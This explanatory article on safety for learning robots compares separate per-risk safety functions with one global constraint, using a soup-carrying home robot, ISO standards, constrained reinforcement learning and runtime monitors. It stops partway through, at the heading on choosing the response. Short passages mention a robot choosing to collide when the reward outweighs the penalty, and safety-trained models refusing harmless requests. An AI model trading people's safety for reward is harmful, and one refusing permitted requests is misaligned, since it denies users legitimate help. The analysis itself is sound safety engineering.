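# Behaviour-based safety for learning robots: a separate safety function and avoidance policy for each class of risk

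## What do safety function, avoidance policy and class of risk mean?

Behaviour-based safety for learning robots is a way of building a robot that learns its tasks but does not rely on that learning alone to keep people from harm. Alongside the learned part, the designer adds several safety functions. Each one watches for a single kind of danger, such as a collision or a fall, and has its own way of getting the robot out of it. The usual alternative is a global constraint, a single limit or cost that has to cover every danger in every activity. There is no founding paper or school under this name. The idea draws on factory machine safety, on a style of robot control from the 1980s and on recent research into learning robots. (The phrase "behaviour-based safety" also names an unrelated workplace programme that tries to change workers' habits.)

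A wheeled home robot is carrying a bowl of hot soup from the kitchen to the table. People cross its path, and part of the route runs close to a step, so the robot could hit someone, spill the soup or tip over. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If a child runs out in front of the robot, braking hard makes a collision less likely but throws the soup forward, quite possibly onto the child.

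### Harm, hazard and risk

Machine safety engineers use these words more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Their definitions come from the international standard ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010). Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The hot soup is therefore a hazard all the way to the table, even if none of it spills. The risk depends on how likely a spill is and how badly the soup would scald someone.

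Some hazards are present all the time, like a moving arm or a hot surface. Others appear unexpectedly. One of ISO's examples is a fall caused by acceleration or deceleration, which can happen when a top-heavy robot brakes too sharply.

The standard's definition of harm excludes damage to pets, property and the environment, so soup spilled on a child's arm counts as harm but soup spilled on the carpet does not. Robotics researchers usually use a broader definition, under which a robot also fails if it breaks its own hardware or drops what it carries.

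A class of risk is a group of hazards that share a cause, a way of detecting them and a suitable response. Hitting a shin and hitting a door frame belong to one class, because the same distance sensors detect both obstacles and the robot can stop or swerve to avoid either. Spilling belongs to another class, because detecting the risk requires different measurements (the tilt of the bowl, the acceleration of the base) and the suitable response is to move gently. The designer chooses how to group hazards, and the classes can overlap. If the robot bumps into someone and the soup then scalds them, the accident belongs to both classes.

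### The task policy and its constraints

A policy is a rule that turns what the robot knows about its present situation into its next command. The task policy is the one that gets the job done. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, write the robot's motion as

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, $w_k$ stands for random disturbances and $\pi_k$ is the policy. For the soup robot, the state would include its position and speed, the tilt of the bowl and where nearby people are. The command would set the wheel speeds.

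In a learning robot, training produces some or all of $\pi$. Two methods are common. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, often in simulation first, and receives a number called the reward after each step. It might earn a large reward for reaching the table and lose a little for every second on the way. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. In learning from demonstration, a person performs the task, perhaps by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and training fits the policy to the recorded movements. Farajtabar and Charbonneau (2024), in *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, count both among the key methods for robots that touch people.

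Many newer robots start from a foundation model, a large model that developers have trained on broad data. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe vision–language–action policies, which connect what such a model has learned from images and text to robot movements. The robot still needs physical experience from demonstrations, simulation or feedback on real attempts. This matters for safety because a policy can only learn from what its training contains, so if the demonstrators never let the bowl slip, the recordings won't show how to keep it from falling.

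A constraint is a condition that the robot's states and commands should satisfy whatever the reward. In the notation of Brunke and colleagues, each constraint $j$ has a function $c^j$, and the robot satisfies it when

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0.$$

For a speed limit, $c^j$ could be the current speed minus the maximum. The review separates three strengths of constraint: a hard constraint holds at every step, a probabilistic one holds with at least a stated probability, and a soft one only penalises violations. Some soft versions limit only the expected total of $c^j$ over a whole run, so a robot can meet the limit on average and still seriously violate the constraint at some moment.

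This formulation allows a designer to use several constraints, since $j$ can range over as many dangers as the designer can write down. But a constraint specifies only what should hold, while a safety function must specify which sensor will detect trouble and what the robot should do next.

### Where "safety function" comes from

The term "safety function" comes from factories. Farajtabar and Charbonneau describe the traditional approach to robot safety as keeping people and robots apart, or keeping forces within a safe range where contact is unavoidable. Designers choose such measures by following a fixed procedure. Under ISO 12100, they first set out how people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each and decide whether it needs reducing. If it does, they should first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then use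 guards and protective devices, and lastly warn the user.

The second step relies largely on safety functions. ISO defines a safety function as a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of a machine's controls that carry out these functions, including how likely those parts are to fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, ties a safety function to a specific hazardous event.

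Apfeld, Hauke and Otto (2015) use a lathe to illustrate safety functions in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute. A safety function generally has a triggering event, a reaction that makes the machine safe, and a dangerous part that the reaction acts on. On the lathe, opening the front safety door (the event) brings the feed axis (the part) to a controlled stop (the reaction). The rear door and the spindle each have a separate function. They accept separate functions even where several dangers overlap in the same spot. One reason is that every extra component makes a function more likely to fail, so a function that covers too much can miss its reliability target.

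Cutting the power makes a lathe safe. Apfeld and colleagues point out that this works for most machines, although a vertical axis can drop when the power goes and needs separate protection. A robot carrying hot soup is more like the vertical axis, because stopping abruptly may cause an accident that another safety function is meant to prevent.

This is why the robot needs an avoidance policy, a programmed or learned rule that determines the robot's actions once a safety function has taken over. Many papers call it a recovery or backup policy. To avoid a spill, it might slow the robot gradually and keep the bowl level. To avoid tipping over, it might steer the robot away from the step and pull in the arm.

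The trigger also changes, because no simple switch, like the one on a door, can detect that soup is about to spill. The safety function instead computes a risk estimate, a number that measures how close the robot is to one class of harm, and takes over when the number crosses a threshold. It must also return control at the right time. The lathe generally has to stay in its safe state until the triggering event is over, and sometimes a person must reset it by hand. A robot that waited for a human reset after every wobble would get little done. Permissiveness is how much useful work the robot can still do with its safety functions active.

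Applying the factory term to learned software is awkward because ISO defines a safety function in terms of its failure, and a note in the 2010 edition excludes software-only items from its concept of failure. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the second edition, brings machine learning into the scope and adds the self-evolving behaviour of AI to what a designer must consider when identifying hazards. The 2024 draft had already dropped the note about software but kept the definition of a safety function word for word.

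### Behaviours that run side by side

The other half of the idea comes from behaviour-based robotics. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot's control system should consist of sensing, planning and execution parts. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) instead divided the system by behaviour and called the result a subsumption architecture.

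Brooks listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects at level 0, through wandering and exploring, up to reasoning about how objects behave. He had built the first two and part of the third. Each level is built as a layer of small modules that exchange messages. At level 0, one module stops the robot if its sonar detects something directly ahead. Another treats every nearby object as a repelling force and turns the robot away when the total force becomes significant. Level 1 adds a module that picks a new heading about every ten seconds and another that adjusts this heading to avoid obstacles. The builder debugs each layer thoroughly and leaves it unchanged when adding the next.

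All the layers run at the same time, and no central module chooses between them. To take control, a higher layer sends a message along a wire into a lower layer, replacing that layer's usual input for a set period. The builder lays these wires in advance, so the order of precedence stays fixed while the robot runs. Arbitration is the general term for deciding which action the robot carries out when several functions try to control it.

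Collision avoidance is the lowest layer, and higher layers can override lower ones. A safety engineer would expect the opposite order, as on the lathe, where the emergency stop overrides everything else. The design is safer than its order suggests, because the level 1 module that overrides the turn-away reflex does its own obstacle avoidance, and the wiring that Brooks describes does not interfere with the stop signal. If a higher layer fails to produce an answer in time, the lower ones keep working without it. Still, "behaviour-based" does not by itself mean that safety takes priority.

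The physical robot was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonars. It wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours, and under autonomous control it hit neither fixed nor moving obstacles, although Brooks noted that the moving ones deliberately moved slowly. This demonstrates that the architecture works, but it is rather weak evidence about safety. The robot also did not learn anything, since Brooks and his colleagues programmed every layer by hand.

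One of his examples is similar to the soup robot's problem. A robot inspecting railway sleepers hears a train. Getting off the track now matters far more than finishing the inspection, but the robot must also keep its balance as it moves away, so it has to avoid two dangers at once.

### Dividing by activity and dividing by danger

Brooks divided control mostly by what the robot is doing. A designer can divide safety the same way, with separate safeguards for walking and grasping, or by what could go wrong, with one safety function for collisions, one for falls and one for spills, whatever the robot is doing. The two divisions cut across each other, as the soup robot shows.

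| Activity | Hitting someone | Spilling | Tipping over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along the hall | A wheel runs into a foot | Soup slops over the rim on a tight bend | A wheel drops off the step |
| Handing over the bowl | The arm knocks the person's face | The bowl tilts as the person takes hold | The outstretched arm pulls the robot off balance |

Each column is a class of risk. The design gives each column its own safety function and avoidance policy, but the rows still matter. A tilt that signals trouble in the hall is necessary when the robot pours soup into a plate, so the spill function must take into account which activity is under way.

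Factory practice already uses both divisions. In automatic mode, opening a lathe's door stops the axis. In setup mode an operator has to work with the door open, so two other functions replace this one: the axis stops when the operator releases an enabling button, or when it exceeds a speed limit. Apfeld and colleagues treat the choice of mode as a safety function too, because the wrong mode would switch off the wrong protection. A person chooses a lathe's mode by turning a key, but a home robot may have to detect for itself that it has switched from carrying to pouring, and it can get this wrong.

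Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, proposes combining the two traditions for autonomous vehicles. He writes that behaviour-based systems are modular and good at trading off contradictory goals but lack a systematic assessment of risk. The short position paper reports no experiments, but it describes an off-road case that closely resembles the soup robot. A vehicle is climbing a slope when its sensors detect an obstacle that had been out of view. Collision avoidance slows the vehicle, the tyres lose their grip, and the vehicle starts to slide and may roll over. Wolf argues that it can be more reasonable to accept the crash and bring the vehicle to a safe state later, when the terrain allows it, as expert drivers do. A collision function alone could not produce that decision because it does not estimate the danger of rolling over.

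## Why not one safety constraint for everything the robot does?

In principle, a global constraint could handle Wolf's sliding vehicle. If a crash has one penalty and a rollover a much larger one, a policy that keeps the total penalty low will crash rather than roll over. The soup robot could weigh a bruise against a scald in the same way. The main attraction of a single constraint is that it compares dangers automatically, whereas separate safety functions need another method to resolve conflicts between them.

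The case against a single safety constraint rests on four claims. A single total can hide a rare, grave harm behind frequent small ones. Different risks need different sensors and develop over different lengths of time. They also need different responses. Finally, engineers can check and update separate parts one at a time. Some of these claims support only separate limits, which a designer can impose on a single policy. Others, if they hold, support separate safety functions with their own avoidance policies, which is a much bigger change to the robot.

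### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which the chances of reaching each new state depend only on the present state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process pairs the reward $r_t$ at each step $t$ with a cost $c_t$, a number that records any harm or rule-breaking at that step. The robot should earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

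$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d.$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs with the policy $\pi$. To cover every danger with this one limit, the designer gives each risk $i$ its own cost $c_t^i$ and a weight $w_i$, then adds the weighted costs to get $c_t = \sum_i w_i c_t^i$. The weights determine how much of one harm counts as equal to a given amount of another.

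The framework does not require this sum. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, a method for learning from recorded data under several constraints, use the version with a separate budget for each risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t^i\right] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

There is still only one policy here, with no separate detector or avoidance policy for each danger.

### One total can hide a collision

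Suppose the soup robot's designer counts a spill as 1 and a collision with a person as 10, and limits the total to 10 per 1,000 tasks. Training produces two candidate policies.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Spills | Collisions | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Both policies stay within the budget. If B delivers the soup slightly faster, it earns more reward and training will favour it. If the designer instead sets separate budgets of 10 spills and 0.1 collisions per 1,000 tasks, policy A passes, but policy B fails because it has ten times as many collisions as allowed.

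A larger weight on collisions would fix this example, but it would also rule out some policies that satisfy both of the separate limits. A designer who thinks one collision is worse than ten spills could give each collision a weight of 200, and policy B would then fail easily. To keep collisions at or below 0.1 however few spills there are, a total budget of 10 needs a collision weight of at least 100. Even at 100, a third policy with 5 spills and 0.08 collisions fails because its weighted sum is 5 + 8 = 13, although it satisfies both separate limits. Raising the total budget to 20 would admit every policy that satisfies both limits, but it would also admit a policy with no spills and 0.2 collisions, twice the intended number. On a graph with spills on one axis and collisions on the other, the separate limits enclose a rectangle and the weighted sum encloses a triangle, so no choice of weights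 can make them match.

A single number can represent the separate limits if it isn't a sum. Ni and colleagues measure overall safety by dividing each cost by its own budget and taking the largest result. Policy A scores 1 and policy B scores 10, and any score above 1 means the robot has broken at least one limit. Adding the costs together loses this information, but a designer can still get one overall score by counting spills and collisions separately first.

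Separate budgets can still allow very unsafe runs if they limit only average costs. *Saute RL* (2022) gives results for a simulated car that has to reach a goal while keeping safety costs low. Under one standard training method the average safety cost was 16.75, but the 99% quantile was 73, so the worst one per cent of runs had safety costs more than four times the average. The paper's own method, which tracks the remaining budget during a run, reduced the average to 0.22 and the 99% quantile to zero. Task reward was only slightly lower (2.81 against 2.91). The task had only one safety cost, so dividing it by risk would not have revealed the bad runs. For a harm as serious as a collision, the designer needs a limit on individual runs as well as a separate budget.

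A strict budget is also hard to check. If the limit is 0.1 collisions per 1,000 tasks, or one in 10,000, the robot would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a collision before a tester could be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

### Why the weights keep changing

The defender of a single constraint has a better reply, which comes from the mathematics of training. The most common way to train a policy under separate budgets is to turn them back into weights. Each budget gets a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$, a penalty rate that is never negative, and training looks for a solution to

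$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \left[ J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big( J_i(\pi) - d_i \big) \right],$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_i$ is the expected total cost of risk $i$. As long as the multipliers stay fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $r_t - \sum_i \lambda_i c_t^i$. The robot is back to a single score with a penalty for each danger.

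The difference is in how the penalties get their values. The training procedure raises a multiplier when the cost exceeds its budget and lowers it when the cost is below budget. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_i - d_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Policy B exceeds its collision budget by 0.9, so the penalty for collisions rises. It is 10 below its spill budget, so the penalty for spills falls, and the next round of training produces a policy that is more careful around people and less careful with the soup.

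The designer therefore has to choose between stating the limits and stating the penalties. Limits are easier to state because they are in units that people can discuss, such as collisions per thousand tasks. The right penalty depends on how much reward the robot must give up to make its behaviour a little safer. In a wide, empty hall, keeping well clear of people delays the soup robot by only a second or two, so a small penalty is enough. In a crowded kitchen, the same caution might add minutes to each delivery, and with the same small penalty training may favour a policy that squeezes past people. A new robot with weaker brakes would need a different penalty again. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain in formal terms that suitable penalties depend on the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and that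 the designer usually does not know these probabilities.

In simulations, a robot's behaviour can depend heavily on the size of the penalty. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a four-legged robot had to run in a circle while respecting a constraint. With a penalty of 1 it violated the constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that the same penalties could produce drastically different behaviour in different simulated bodies. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed penalty weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and recorded the highest that could be used before the system lost a quarter of its unpenalised return. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two others and 30 in another two.

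Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test, reported in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. In four tasks, a simple robot had to navigate while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a robot with legs or other joints had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. For each task they tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per weight. The best weight varied greatly between tasks, and within a task it changed with the cost limit. They had rescaled the training signal so that reward and cost had equal influence at a weight of 1, so a difference in units probably does not explain the result.

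Adjusting the weight automatically did not reliably solve the problem. On one of the navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues compared the best fixed weight with two automatic methods. All three finished with average costs above the limit, at 25.48, 25.52 and 30.84. When they lowered the limit to 10, one of the automatic methods still finished at 27.47. So a designer who specifies a separate collision budget can't assume the trained robot will stay within it.

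These experiments show that weights are fragile, but they do not compare one summed budget with several separate ones. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) comes a little closer, training controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with several constraints and only three reward coefficients. It tested them in simulation and in the real world, and reports far less tuning than such controllers usually need, which is some evidence that limits carry over from one robot to another better than weights do. Each robot still had a single policy that had to satisfy all the constraints at once.

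Sometimes no fixed set of weights works. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a robot monitors two regions with a connecting area between them. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the connecting area. It can stay in either region indefinitely but must leave the connecting area after one step. A good policy is to toss a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves. Suppose the designer instead replaces the requirements with a fixed reward for each place. If the reward is higher in one region than in the other, the best policy never returns to the region with the lower reward. If the two regions have equal rewards, higher than the connecting area's, the robot does best by staying in one region for ever. If their rewards are equal but lower than the connecting area's, the robot spends half its time in the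 connecting area, leaving only half for the two regions, which together need two thirds. If all three rewards are equal, every policy gets the same score, including those that ignore a region.

They solve this by continually adjusting the weights while the robot works, so that a neglected region becomes more valuable over time. They say such problems are not contrived. However, the example concerns places to visit, not harms to avoid, and it is unclear how often safety budgets would behave this way.

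### Different sensors and time scales

Different risks need different measurements. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning, uses five types of constraint. The obstacle constraint depends only on whether the robot hits a solid obstacle, while the height constraint measures a larger violation the further the robot rises above the limit. The other three apply when the robot moves too fast, leaves a permitted region or touches the ground with the wrong limb.

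This argument is weaker than it seems. Different sensors require separate measurements, but one cost function can take all of them as input and add up the results, so the sensors don't require separate constraints.

Differing time scales are a more serious difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, discusses drones that must avoid collisions while maintaining a communication network. They must avoid collisions in every state, but a limit on communication delay may apply to the average over some period. The book concludes that a single reward signal cannot express such different requirements cleanly. It also warns that a robot with a penalty of −100 for collisions may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than 100 in reward elsewhere.

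The soup robot has a similar mix of risks, since it must avoid collisions at every moment but uses up its battery over hours. For such a mix, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) proposes giving each risk its own cost, threshold and safety critic (a learned estimate of the cost still to come). A state counts as safe only if it is safe for every risk. This is close to having separate risk estimates, although the robot would still act through one policy.

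Separate constraints also make it easier to suspend one of them. *CaT* (2024) describes training a four-legged robot, Solo-12, with some constraints for safety and others for a natural-looking gait. The gait constraints applied only on flat ground. The researchers trained the policy in simulation and then transferred it to the real robot. An odd gait isn't dangerous, so this did not test relaxing a safety limit, but a designer could use the same technique to suspend the tilt limit while the soup robot pours. With one summed cost, the designer would have to write the exception into the sum and then check whether the overall budget still made sense.

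### Different responses

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a walking robot may need its next step to catch its weight, so freezing its joints mid-stride can make it fall. Stopping can also be a mistake for a stable robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the robot's plan and leave it standing there with the pan. They propose that the robot instead slow down, keep 1.0 metre from the child rather than the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision, and put the pan down farther away.

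So a robot needs more than one response, but that doesn't mean it needs more than one policy. With the right experience, a single policy could learn to brake in an empty corridor and to slow gently when the robot is carrying soup. The case for separate avoidance policies has to rest on other grounds, such as how easily a robot can learn each response and how well engineers can verify it. Researchers have tested ease of learning by training robots with one policy and robots with separate policies, and those comparisons are better evidence than any argument from first principles.

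The hot pan example also fits poorly with a strict separation between classes of risk. Burns and collisions have different causes, but the robot avoids burning the child by treating the child as a larger obstacle, so it relies mostly on the part that prevents collisions.

### Checking and updating one part at a time

If the soup robot's owner buys a shallower bowl, an engineer can adjust a separate spill function without changing the collision function. A single learned policy is harder to change. Ni and colleagues point out that methods based on Lagrange multipliers usually need full retraining when a budget changes, and that different constraints can push the same network in conflicting directions during training. This objection applies to separate budgets as well as a single one if one network has to satisfy them all.

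Their own method is partly modular. A small network for each constraint predicts how much reward the robot can still earn within what remains of that constraint's budget. The researchers train these networks one at a time and freeze them, then train another network to combine the predictions into a target for the shared network that chooses the actions. They report better results than earlier methods on combinations of budgets absent from the training data. But the shared network still determines every movement, so an engineer could not certify the robot's response to one danger by examining only that danger's network.

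Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, put the constraints outside the main model, in a second model called the observer. The observer checks each proposed response and can block it, have the main model generate another or redirect the interaction. Designers can change the observer's rules without retraining the main model. The team has used the system for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming tense situations in schools. The danger in these settings is an inappropriate response, so they provide little evidence about physical dangers such as moving arms or hot soup.

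Each additional check also has drawbacks. Ramnauth and colleagues note that many checks are themselves learned and make mistakes, and that stacking them can slow a system down. False alarms also add up. If a robot has five safety functions and each needlessly interrupts 2% of tasks, independently of the others, together they will needlessly interrupt almost 10% of tasks.

Testing each part alone does not show that the parts work together. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) warns that two layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would cause alone if they represent the world differently or their timing does not match. In the soup robot, the collision function might rely on full braking while the spill function limits how hard the robot can brake. Each could pass its own test, but the robot would still stop too late.

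### The case for modular guardrails

In a February 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues argue that robots with foundation models cannot be deployed safely without a modular structure. They divide safety into three kinds. Action safety is about physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and keeping forces low. Decision safety is about whether an action makes sense in context, so a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove even if it can do so without hitting anything. Human-centred safety is about whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy.

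The proposal combines external and internal modularity. External modularity separates the safety system from the foundation model, so that the two do not share parameters or training objectives and are less likely to make the same mistake. Internal modularity divides the safety system into specialised parts that engineers can test and replace independently. One layer monitors the robot's perception, plans and commands. A second layer intervenes through a decision gate, which can reject a plan before the robot starts, and an action gate, which can change individual commands just before they reach the motors.

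Kim and colleagues reject several alternatives. One is to train the foundation model itself to be safe, which they consider useful but insufficient because nothing stops the model's mistakes from reaching the motors. The others add only one kind of external protection. A filter that enforces physical limits won't detect that handing someone a knife can be dangerous. A language model that checks plans might detect this, but it can hallucinate, and it cannot guarantee that the robot will carry out an approved plan safely. Methods that infer what people want improve the interaction but cannot enforce a hard limit. They also call a single learned safety system for everything fragile, because tasks and environments change after training and real-world data contains very few catastrophic failures.

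The paper offers arguments but no experiments. Its three deployment examples, including the hot pan, are hypothetical, as are the distances in them. Kim and colleagues call the examples existence proofs, but imagined cases can only illustrate possible failures, not show how often they happen or whether the modular design would prevent them.

Their reasoning also supports external modularity more strongly than internal modularity. If the problem with a safely trained model is that nothing stops it when it is wrong, one independent filter with a global constraint would solve that problem too. The shortage of data on catastrophic failures does not favour several modules either, since five learned detectors need examples of disasters just as much as one does. The proposed modules also mostly correspond to stages of the robot's control system, so the same action gate handles collisions, joint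 limits and excessive force. This supports dividing up safety in some way, but not a separate function and avoidance policy for each class of risk.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a safety module that uses a foundation model may have learned from the same data as the model it monitors, so both could fail together. They add that large models may respond too slowly, and that if every module applies its strictest standard, the robot may reject good plans and stop unnecessarily. They therefore want the modules to coordinate how cautious each one is.

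### Safety inside the model

Sinha and colleagues (September 2026) are less sure that safety can be divided into distinct kinds. They distinguish physical safety from semantic safety, which covers common-sense rules such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. But they place the two on a spectrum, because breaking a common-sense rule has physical consequences and judging a physical danger can require an understanding of the scene. A blanket on a space heater illustrates both points. They leave open whether the two kinds of safety need separate techniques or one set of methods could cover both.

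They also object to treating safety as something engineers can add to a finished robot. In their view, it should shape the choice of training data, the design and training of the model, how the robot handles uncertainty and even the hardware. A robot without a sense of smell, for instance, can't detect spoiled milk before serving it, whatever its software does. They support guardrails as a final layer that complements this work. Their paper is a perspective, so it does not provide experimental evidence against Kim and colleagues.

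Building safety into the model is useful because a robot that rarely proposes dangerous plans rarely needs interrupting. A broadly trained model may also recognise a danger that nobody thought to list, such as a blanket on a heater, which collision and spill functions would both miss. But training cannot guarantee safety. Ramnauth and colleagues describe its assurances as statistical, not formal, and note that models trained for safety often refuse harmless requests.

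A designer can do both, and Kim and colleagues present their guardrails as a complement to further training of the model. The two papers differ more over how finely to divide the protection outside the model. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the guardrails of a general-purpose robot may have to be "safety generalists", able to recognise dangers across the robot's whole range of tasks. They consider it infeasible to list every common-sense constraint in advance. For collisions and falls, however, engineers can often specify which physical states are unsafe and test for them, so the case for separate safety functions is stronger for dangers of this kind.

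## How is a safety function for one class of risk written down?

A safety function for a physical danger can be written in one line, such as "if a person comes within a certain distance, brake". The hard part is choosing the distance and deciding whether braking is the right response and when the robot can resume its task. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a project summary from LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, France, describes the usual way of making these decisions as ad hoc. Existing monitors also have very few responses, such as cutting the power permanently.

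The laboratory's own method is the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF). Its main paper is *SMOF* (2018). *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from the same group, explains in detail how the method worked on two industrial robots. The engineer models each danger separately and gets a set of rules for it, so each set is close to a safety function for one class of risk. The rules run on a safety monitor, a component separate from the robot's main control software.

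To write a safety function for one class of risk, the engineer names the hazard and states a condition that must always hold. The engineer then chooses what the robot will measure, sets a margin before the limit, chooses a response, and decides when the task policy gets control back.

### Naming the hazard and stating the condition

SMOF starts with a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML. UML is a standard notation for diagrams of how a system works, including the messages that pass between a robot and its operator. In HAZOP, engineers apply guide words such as "no", "later" or "other than" to each step of a process and ask what would happen. The slides *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) give the example of a factory robot that carries open boxes of parts. In one step, the robot calculates how to move its arm back to its home position. Using the guide word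 "no", the team considered what would happen if the calculation ignored the need to keep the box level. Parts could fall on someone, which the team rated as moderately severe.

For the soup robot, one step might be "release the bowl". Applying "early" to this step means the robot lets go before the person has a firm grip.

For each hazard that the monitor could do something about, the engineer then writes a safety invariant, a condition on measurable quantities that must always hold. For a speed limit, the invariant is $v < v_{\max}$. Other invariants need more thought. No monitor can guarantee that the robot never touches a person, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. The engineer can instead require that the robot not be moving when it touches a person, which braking can achieve.

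### Choosing the measurements and a margin

An invariant divides the robot's possible states into acceptable ones and catastrophic ones, which SMOF treats as irreversible. A rule that acts only when the robot reaches a catastrophic state is too late, so the engineer adds a margin. This creates warning states, which the robot must pass through on its way from a safe state to a catastrophic one. For a speed limit, the model needs only three values:

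- 0 if the speed is below $v_{\max} - \text{margin}$
- 1 if it is within the margin
- 2 if it has reached $v_{\max}$ or more

The engineer also rules out physically impossible changes, such as a jump from 0 to 2 without passing through 1, and the model allows every other change. This suits learning robots, because the method doesn't depend on the task policy behaving sensibly. Rules that are safe in the model are safe even for a policy that always accelerates at the worst moment. Masson describes no learned policy in either of her case studies, so they don't test this advantage.

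Masson calls for a worst-case analysis to set the width of the margin, which the three-valued model does not determine. The analysis covers how the robot moves and how long the monitor takes to detect a problem and react.

### How far ahead the soup robot must act

Suppose the soup robot is driving towards a person who is walking towards it. The safety function has to act while there is still enough room for the robot to stop before they meet. The distance it needs is

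$$S = \underbrace{v_R\,t_r + \frac{v_R^2}{2a}}_{\text{robot}} + \underbrace{v_H\left(t_r + \frac{v_R}{a}\right)}_{\text{person}} + e,$$

where $v_R$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ its reaction time, $a$ its deceleration, $v_H$ the person's speed and $e$ an allowance for sensor error.

The robot drives at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and can brake at 2 m/s². It covers 0.20 m before the brakes act and another 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.45 m to stop. This takes 0.7 seconds, during which a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 m. The function must therefore act when the robot and the person are 1.57 m apart, or 1.67 m if the distance sensor can be wrong by 10 cm.

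Braking at 2 m/s² might throw the soup out of the bowl. If the robot can brake at no more than 0.5 m/s², the distance triples.

| | Hard braking, 2 m/s² | Gentle braking, 0.5 m/s² | Gentle braking from 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.06 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.25 m | 1.00 m | 0.09 m |
| Time until the robot stands still | 0.7 s | 2.2 s | 0.8 s |
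| Person's travel in that time | 1.12 m | 3.52 m | 1.28 m |
| Distance at which to act, before sensor error | 1.57 m | 4.72 m | 1.43 m |

Most of the 4.72 m comes from the person's movement. Many kitchens are shorter than that, so the robot would stop whenever someone walked in. Driving more slowly while carrying soup is a better solution, as the last column shows. At 0.3 m/s the robot can brake gently and still need less room than it did at full speed with hard braking, although the trip takes more than three times as long.

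ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work alongside people, calculates its minimum protective distance from the same parts, plus allowances for how far a person can reach and for measurement error. *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety* (Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers often take a simpler approach, replacing a robot's cage with a fixed zone and stopping the robot when anyone enters, which can cause excessive downtime. A fixed zone has to be large enough for the robot's highest speed, even when the robot is barely moving.

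The calculation depends on its assumptions, such as the person's speed. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 2.1 m during the 0.7 seconds of hard braking, so the robot would have to act at 2.55 m. The calculation also ensures only that the robot is standing still when the person reaches it. In the worst case, the person walks into a stationary robot holding a bowl of hot soup and may be scalded, even though the collision invariant is satisfied.

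### Choosing the response

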